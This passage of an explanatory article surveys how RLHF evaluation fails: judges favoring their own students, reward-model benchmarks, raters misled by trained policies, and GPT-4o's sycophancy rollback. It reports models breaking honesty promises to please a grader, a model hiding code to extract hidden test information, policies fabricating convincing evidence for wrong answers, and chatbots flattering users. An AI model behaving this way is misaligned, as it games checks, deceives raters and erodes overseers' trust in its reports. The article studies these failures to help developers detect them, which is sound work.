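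Their main experiment concerns a less obvious bias, which they call preference leakage. A judge may favor a "student" model trained on answers written by the judge itself or by a related model. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.3 each answer the same 30,000 prompts, then fine-tuned a separate copy of a smaller model on each set of answers. The three large models then judged the students against each other.

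The leakage score for two judges measures how far each judge's win rate for its own student exceeds the two judges' average win rate for that student, as a percentage of that average. The table gives scores for students based on Mistral 7B, with GPT and Gemini models as judges. The last column converts each score into a win rate, assuming the students are equally good and the judges equally biased.

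| How the judge relates to the training data | Leakage score | Judge prefers its own student |
|---|---|---|
| It wrote the answers | 23.6% | 62% |
| It trained the model that wrote the answers | 19.3% to 22.3% | 60% to 61% |
| A model from the same series wrote the answers | 8.9% | 54% |
| An older model from the same family is the judge | 2.8% | 51% |
| It only chose between answers, for DPO | 5.2% | 53% |

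The DPO result is the closest to training on preferences, and it is reassuringly small. In that setup, the student learned which answers the judge preferred without copying the judge's writing. But the score captures only favoritism that the two judges don't share. It was −0.1% for GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 with students based on Mistral, which could mean that the judges were fair to each other's students or that they had similar tastes.

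Hiding the models' names doesn't prevent leakage. The judges were no better than chance at recognizing their own students' answers, but a small classifier could identify which of the three students had written an answer with 82% accuracy. The students had evidently picked up recognizable habits. When another model rewrote the answers to remove their style, the leakage score for GPT and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Removing the answers' formatting had nearly the same effect.

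Li and colleagues also tried to correct judges on pairs that people had already labeled. Asking the judge to avoid bias didn't help. The best method used a separate set of examples to estimate the judge's bias and adjust for it, which reduced their measure of biased errors from 17.8 to 7.3. Leakage was smallest on questions with definite answers, such as math, where an LLM judge is also easiest to replace with a program.

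### What reward-model benchmarks predict

Developers can also test the reward model before training a policy against it. A reward-model benchmark contains prompts with good and bad answers and measures how often the reward model gives a good answer the highest score. A high benchmark score is useful only if it predicts how good the resulting policy will be. However, *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reported that, among the best reward models, scores on RewardBench, then the main benchmark, correlated negatively with the performance of policies trained with them.

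*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor to RewardBench with 1,865 prompts, most of them unpublished questions from real users. In most categories, a reward model has to pick the one good answer out of four, so guessing gives 25% accuracy. Leading models scored about 20 points lower than on the original. One category, called Ties, tests for arbitrary preferences. If the prompt asks for a color of the rainbow, a reward model should score "red" and "green" about equally and both well above any wrong answer. Otherwise, strong optimization can turn a slight preference for "red" into a policy that hardly ever gives another color.

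Malik and colleagues found that reward models' scores on the new benchmark correlated strongly with their results in best-of-n sampling. The benchmark also helped in choosing a reward model for PPO, but the highest scorer could still be a poor choice. The trained policy could be much worse if the reward model and the policy came from different model lineages. The benchmark's fixed answers can't cover everything a policy might learn to write during PPO.

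Developers may therefore want to train with a reward model closely related to the policy and evaluate with an unrelated one. The benchmark's evaluators also vary in independence. Programs check whether answers follow precise instructions, such as avoiding the letter "u". For factual accuracy, two language models label each answer, and the researchers keep the label only if both agree. If both models share a misconception, the benchmark will count a reward model's judgment as correct when it reflects the same misconception.

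### Models that act on what they think a grader rewards

Two evaluators share an error when they overrate the same kind of answer. A capable policy could cause a similar problem by working out what a grader rewards and adapting to it. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI tested for this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its beliefs about what the grader rewards guide its behavior.

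Reward-seeking is hard to detect when the grader rewards what the developers want, because seeking reward and following the developers' wishes lead to the same answer. The researchers therefore changed the model's beliefs so that the grader and the developers wanted different things. They generated thousands of invented documents, such as style guides and meeting transcripts, and fine-tuned two copies of a model on opposite versions. In one version, the grader rewards completing the task while OpenAI's leadership values honesty, and in the other these preferences are swapped. If the copies behave differently, their beliefs about the grader and the leadership must be responsible. Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would be less reliable, since a model may recognize the test and answer accordingly.

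The researchers applied this method to checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. In one test, the model had to break an explicit promise of honesty to complete a coding task.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when documents said the grader rewards task completion | Broke the promise when documents said the grader rewards honesty |
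|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Believing that the grader rewarded task completion roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise at the early checkpoint and multiplied them by almost 70 at the late one. In 14 coding evaluations that were only about style, such as which quotation marks to use, later checkpoints also sided more with the grader. In a separate experiment with gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, a version trained to exploit flawed tests shifted its behavior toward the grader's preference by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the original.

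These figures aren't estimates of how often the released o3 breaks promises, because the checkpoints had no safety training and the researchers had implanted the beliefs. The increase during training also comes from a single run. To check the method, the researchers trained other models to please either the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On a set of short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model had learned to please.

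If a policy does seek reward, an independent evaluator may not be enough. The policy could do well with both a strict fact-checker and another grader by giving the first accurate answers and the second answers that only look right. Højmark and colleagues argue that good results on alignment tests would then no longer distinguish a model that does what its developers intend from one that will behave badly when nobody is checking. A policy could exploit even a checkable outcome if it can discover how the check works. Højmark and colleagues cite an evaluation by METR, an independent testing organization, in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to extract information about a task's hidden tests.

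## Evaluation by the people whose judgments trained the model

Human raters can catch errors that an automated evaluator shares with the reward model, so many developers treat a new comparison by raters as the final test of a policy. But the reward model was trained on people's choices, and if the raters valued the wrong thing during training, the same raters will value it again in the test.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, distinguish the reward used in training, the raters' verdict, and whether an answer is actually correct. If we could put all three on one scale, the reward model's error on held-out prompts would split into two parts:

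held-out reward − true quality = (held-out reward − raters' valuation) + (raters' valuation − true quality).

Suppose a confident tone doesn't make an answer any better, but raters add 2 points for it and the reward model adds 3. Comparing the reward model's scores with new ratings from the same raters under the same instructions would show the 1-point difference, but not the raters' own 2-point error.

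### The summarizer that copied

In OpenAI's first summarization project, the raters who evaluated the model came from the same company as those whose choices had trained it, and followed the same instructions. Ziegler and colleagues trained the model on 60,000 human choices in 2019, and raters then preferred its summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time for Reddit posts and 84% of the time for news articles. The researchers found the Reddit result worrying because the model was not actually a better writer than almost everyone on Reddit.

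The model had learned to copy, although nothing in its design favored copying. It reproduced whole sentences 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news articles. It copied selectively, beginning with the post's first three words 28% of the time overall but only 0.2% of the time when the post opened with a word like "hi" or "hello". The feedback may not have caused this selectivity, because the original model also skipped greetings.

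The one major advantage of copying was accuracy. To measure it, the researchers read 30 summaries per model from each source and counted those that made only statements the source supported.

| Training | Accurate summaries of Reddit posts | Accurate summaries of news |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond pretraining | 6 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
| Supervised | 8 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Supervised, then human feedback | 11 of 30 | 20 of 30 |
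| Human feedback only | 26 of 30 | 29 of 30 |

The supervised models paraphrased more, but they often swapped names or merged sentences into something false. Raters had instructions to penalize information that wasn't in the text but none about copying, so a rater who followed them had good reason to choose a copied summary. New raters with the same instructions might well have made that choice too.

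The raters preferred a Reddit post's first three sentences, copied without any model, to the human summary 97% of the time and to the trained model's summary 55% of the time. Accuracy doesn't explain why they liked copying so much more than human summaries. Ziegler and colleagues concluded that the raters were judging something other than the quality the model was supposed to learn. They suspected that some raters mainly checked for copying, which is quick, and that continuous data collection had made this habit harder to catch. They didn't test that explanation, and some of the human summaries may have been poor.

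The agreement rates also suggest that the raters shared a standard that differed from the researchers'. When choosing the best of four Reddit summaries, two researchers agreed 61% of the time, two raters 46%, and a rater and a researcher only 38%. If the raters were just less careful than the researchers, they should have agreed with a researcher more often than with each other, as they did on the cheerful-writing task (44% with a researcher, 38% with each other). The sample of about 100 questions per task is too small to be sure of the difference, but other projects could easily make the same comparison.

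Ziegler and colleagues called it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same people whose judgments trained it. Such a test shows that the model has learned to satisfy those people, who may not be judging what the developers care about. The researchers published samples so that readers could judge the model themselves.

### Training the raters

For the follow-up project in 2020, Stiennon and colleagues worked much more closely with their raters. They gave the raters detailed instructions, answered questions in a shared chat room, and sent regular feedback on their work. They trained every rater to agree with the researchers and measured agreement throughout the project. Collecting the training data took thousands of hours of the raters' time and a lot of the researchers' time.

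The 2020 raters agreed with the researchers about as often as the researchers agreed with each other. The 2019 figures aren't directly comparable because those raters chose among four summaries instead of two. Relative to chance, the 2019 raters agreed with the researchers only about a third as much as the researchers agreed with each other.

Simple copying did poorly on Reddit posts in the 2020 evaluations. On news, raters preferred an article's first three sentences to the reference summary, and the researchers generally agreed when they checked these judgments by hand. So the 2019 raters may have been partly right about news. The smaller 2020 policy beat human summaries 61% of the time. This is better evidence of good summaries than the earlier 96%, because the 2020 raters judged the qualities the researchers wanted and the researchers had filtered out many bad human summaries.

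Training raters this way can't correct a mistake that the researchers make too. Stiennon and colleagues also think researchers' labels are probably the wrong standard for tasks where people disagree about what good behavior is. They suggest hiring raters from the groups that the model affects.

### Wrong answers that convince raters

Raters may also know what they are looking for and still be unable to tell whether an answer has it. Wen and colleagues measured this on two tasks with known answers, using models with 7 billion parameters. In one task, a policy based on Llama 2 chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and wrote an argument for its choice. In the other, a policy based on DeepSeek-Coder wrote a program to solve a problem.

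The researchers hired 35 experienced readers to judge answers to questions and 10 students with Python experience to judge programs. Raters had 3 minutes for each answer and 10 minutes for each program, which they could run on their own test cases. They didn't know whether an answer came from before or after RLHF, and they earned more for correct judgments. The researchers sampled 250 questions for each task. The table shows how often raters were wrong overall, and how often they accepted an answer to a question that both versions of the policy got wrong.

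| Task and source of the reward | Raters' error rate before → after RLHF | Wrong answers accepted before → after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, human judgments of similar arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The share of answers that raters approved rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while the share of correct answers barely changed. A developer relying on these raters would have reported an improvement that hadn't happened. After training on judgments of similar arguments, raters did worse than chance.

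The trained policy's arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, and its fabricated evidence was more convincing. One wrong answer about open-access journals included a made-up quotation full of economic statistics, and the rater cited those statistics as a reason to agree. The trained policy's programs were harder to read, so raters relied more on their own tests, and some incorrect programs passed every test a rater wrote. Raters used the full three minutes on questions both before and after RLHF, and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained policy, so laziness doesn't explain their mistakes.

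The three-minute limit matters a lot because the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or perhaps 3,700 words, and most people could read only a fifth of that in the time. The result is therefore most relevant to raters who can't read the whole source. Such raters are common in practice, and Wen and colleagues note that people who vote on chatbots' answers often spend about a minute.

The programming result is less surprising than it looks, because a policy trained to pass simple tests will get good at passing them. Wen and colleagues had too few human judgments to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests, which imitated how raters checked code in a pilot study. This reward did track raters' verdicts almost as well as one rater's verdicts tracked another's. The result with Chatbot Arena votes is stronger evidence of an unintended effect, because those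 votes were a standard source of human preferences and the researchers hadn't designed them for this task.

When Wen and colleagues rewarded correct answers instead, the policies became more accurate, and their remaining mistakes misled raters far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, caused the problem. A detector that uses a model's internal activity did no better than chance at spotting the misleading programs, although it worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code.

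### Users who reward flattery

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, and withdrew it within days because it was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update also fueled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. It added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

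The update's behavior generally looked good in OpenAI's offline tests, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test, which compares versions on live users, seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the behavior felt "slightly off", but nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy, and no test before release measured it. OpenAI trusted the users' reactions over the experts' impressions. It finished the release on a Friday, changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night, and began restoring the old version on Monday.

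In its initial explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. The longer account is more cautious. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI thinks several may have combined to cause the problem. Neither account describes an experiment that removed only the thumbs ratings, so we don't know how much the ratings contributed. The A/B test was a weak check on the ratings because new users were giving the same kind of quick reaction to answers written for them.

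OpenAI then changed its release policy so that problems such as hallucination, deception, unreliability and a bad personality can block a release, even if the only evidence is testers' impressions and the A/B results look good. The company also said it would add sycophancy tests, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release.

A study by Cheng and colleagues, published in *Science* in March 2026, suggests that other preference tests would make the same mistake. According to Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026), the 11 language models tested took the user's side 49% more often than people did, both on general requests for advice and on posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. This difference is relative, so if people supported the user in 40 cases out of 100, the models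 would do so in about 60. When users described harmful or illegal behavior, the models endorsed it 47% of the time.

In the Reddit posts, most commenters thought the writer was in the wrong. The Jerusalem Post reports that the models sided with users in 51% of dilemmas where people disagreed. One person asked about leaving trash on a branch in a park that had no trash cans. O'Brien (2026), in *AI is so sycophantic there's a Reddit channel called 'AITA'*, writes that ChatGPT blamed the park and called the person "commendable" for looking for a can. A popular reply on Reddit said visitors should take their trash home.

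More than 2,400 participants then discussed a conflict with either a sycophantic or a less sycophantic model. Those who got the sycophantic model became more certain that they were right and less willing to apologize. They also trusted its answers more and said they would be more likely to use it again for similar questions. Participants rated both models equally objective. According to O'Brien, a more neutral tone made no difference, so the effect came from what the model said about the person's actions.

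If these participants had been the raters, they would probably have preferred the sycophantic model. The experiment doesn't show that preference training made the 11 models sycophantic, although O'Brien quotes an earlier Anthropic paper's view that human preferences probably contribute to sycophancy. The study measured what people said they would do about the conflict, and they might behave differently later.

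### When a preference can be mistaken

If the goal is to give people what they prefer, it is reasonable to think that on some tasks none of these raters made an error. When Ziegler and colleagues asked for the most vividly descriptive continuation of a story, there was little to judge by except readers' impressions. The same raters can judge that well, though other readers may have different tastes.

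The raters in Wen and colleagues' experiment, however, were trying to find the right answer and often chose the wrong one. Personal advice is a harder case. Some people want comfort, and a sycophantic model may give them exactly that. But a person who wants an honest opinion and mistakes flattery for one is wrong by their own standard. Users' preferences also leave out the other person in the conflict, who doesn't get to rate the advice.

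What counts as an error depends on which of Coyne's three roles the raters have. The table applies these roles to testing, with separate rows for the two kinds of evidence.

| Raters' role | What would be an error | How developers can check |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the developers' judgment | A choice the developers would reject | Compare choices with the developers' own |
| Supply evidence about a fact | A false judgment | Use known answers or qualified experts |
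| Supply evidence about a community's views | A misleading picture of the community | Survey a representative sample |
| Exercise authority | An unfair process for reaching the decision | Examine how raters were chosen and what they were asked |

Low agreement between raters is a warning sign in the first two rows. In the other two, it may just reflect real differences of opinion, so removing unusual raters would make the result worse.

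The 2019 summarization raters were supposed to judge summaries as the researchers would, so their preference for copying was an error if the researchers would have rejected it. The role of ChatGPT users is less clear. A thumbs-up may mean that an answer was correct, pleasant or conveniently short. It would be hard to argue that these clicks have authority, because the people who click aren't a representative sample and aren't asked how ChatGPT should treat everyone else. OpenAI now says it is responsible for interpreting user feedback correctly, which amounts to treating the clicks as evidence.

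Coyne recommends collecting separate judgments for different qualities. Experts could check medical facts, a representative group could decide how a model handles political controversies, and the developers could choose its tone. This would cost more, and someone would still have to decide how much each quality counts, but errors would be easier to identify. Coyne also warns against crediting raters with decisions that the company controls, because this makes the company look less responsible for harm.

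### How further rounds can entrench an error

Further rounds of feedback bring the reward model closer to the raters' judgments. In the confident-tone example, new comparisons would lower the reward model's estimate from 3 points to the raters' 2, and the policy would probably become less overconfident. After that, more comparisons from the same raters would only reinforce the 2-point estimate, even though the true value of a confident tone is zero. If developers train harder against the improved reward model, the policy may become more overconfident again.

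Checks on raters' work can make this worse. Suppose that on a quarter of comparisons, the same 80% of raters always choose the more confident answer, while the other 20% check the facts and choose the other one. On the rest, any two raters agree 75% of the time. A rater who favors confidence will agree with a random colleague on 76% of all comparisons, while a fact-checker will agree on only 61%. If the company removes everyone below 70%, it will remove all the fact-checkers. Average agreement would then rise from 73% to 81%, so the data would look better.

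Developers can avoid this by comparing raters' judgments with carefully checked answers instead of with each other's judgments. According to Coyne, InstructGPT's developers usually rejected applicants who agreed with the researchers less than 75% of the time. That would protect the fact-checkers in this example, unless the researchers also favored confident answers.

Raters can also get used to a policy's habits. Ziegler and colleagues originally asked for scores from 1 to 10 but found that raters adjusted their scores as the policy changed. Comparing answers avoids this drift but won't reveal a flaw that all the answers now share.

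More rounds of feedback don't always entrench an error, since raters may start to object when a model's habit becomes extreme. But OpenAI's summarization raters improved between 2019 and 2020 after the company changed how it trained and supervised them. Without those changes, more comparisons from the earlier raters would probably have produced more copying.

### Ways to find errors that raters share

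The easiest remedy is to hire new raters. InstructGPT's new raters had much the same preferences as the original ones, but they also had similar backgrounds. Wen and colleagues' policies misled people who had never supplied training data. New raters are more useful if they also receive different instructions or have a different relationship to the answer. For personal advice, a developer could ask someone who isn't involved in the conflict, as in the comparison with Reddit commenters. That person would still hear only one side, and a forum can have its own biases.

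Developers can also test for a suspected shortcut. The copied first three sentences in the 2019 project were a good test because their high win rate showed that raters would accept copied text as a summary. A developer worried about flattery could add a compliment to otherwise identical answers and see whether the win rate rises. Ziegler and colleagues suggest a different approach, in which raters describe or correct an answer's problems. Two people may disagree about which flaw is worse but still agree that both are real.

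Experts with more time can find errors that ordinary raters miss. The correct answers for Wen and colleagues' reading questions came from groups of three to five people with no time limit. Checking every training comparison this way is too expensive, but a sample is often enough. If raters' errors rose as much as in the programming experiment, checking 200 programs from before training and 200 from after would measure the rise to within about 9 percentage points, which is precise enough to show it clearly. With 50 of each, the margin would be 19 points, and the rise could be due to chance.

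Experts also need to know what to look for and have enough influence to stop a release. Some of OpenAI's testers sensed a problem with GPT-4o, but they weren't looking for sycophancy, and the company overruled them. Wen and colleagues warn that developers who check a few examples themselves can miss the same convincing mistakes as raters.

AI assistance could make expert checking cheaper. Paul Christiano, who led the OpenAI team behind the 2020 summarization project, argues in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* that RLHF can leave behaviors that "look fine but are actually bad". He suggests giving people better tools for judging answers they can't easily check themselves. Another model might criticize an answer, write test cases or argue the other side. Wen and colleagues caution that researchers had tested few of these methods on subtle, misleading errors.

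The most useful criticism points to something a rater can verify, such as a line in the passage that contradicts the answer or an input that makes a program fail. If the assistant just says that an answer is wrong, raters may replace their own errors with the assistant's. An assistant trained to win raters' approval could also learn to write persuasive but false criticism.

When correct answers are known, they provide the clearest check on raters' judgments. Developers can mix questions with known answers into an ordinary evaluation and measure raters' mistakes before and after training. The responses being rated should come from the latest policy, because raters who catch an older model's mistakes may still miss new ones. Even then, a low error rate on math problems doesn't show that raters can judge relationship advice.

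People may judge advice better a month later, when they know whether it helped, so developers may have to wait before asking them to rate it. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Continued use is a poor substitute for these later ratings, since participants in Cheng and colleagues' study said they were more likely to return to the sycophantic model. Developers would learn more by randomly assigning users to two versions and later asking whether they had resolved the conflict they had asked about, and, where possible, asking the other person too. This would be slow, and many people wouldn't reply, but the answers would depend less on how pleasant the original conversation was.
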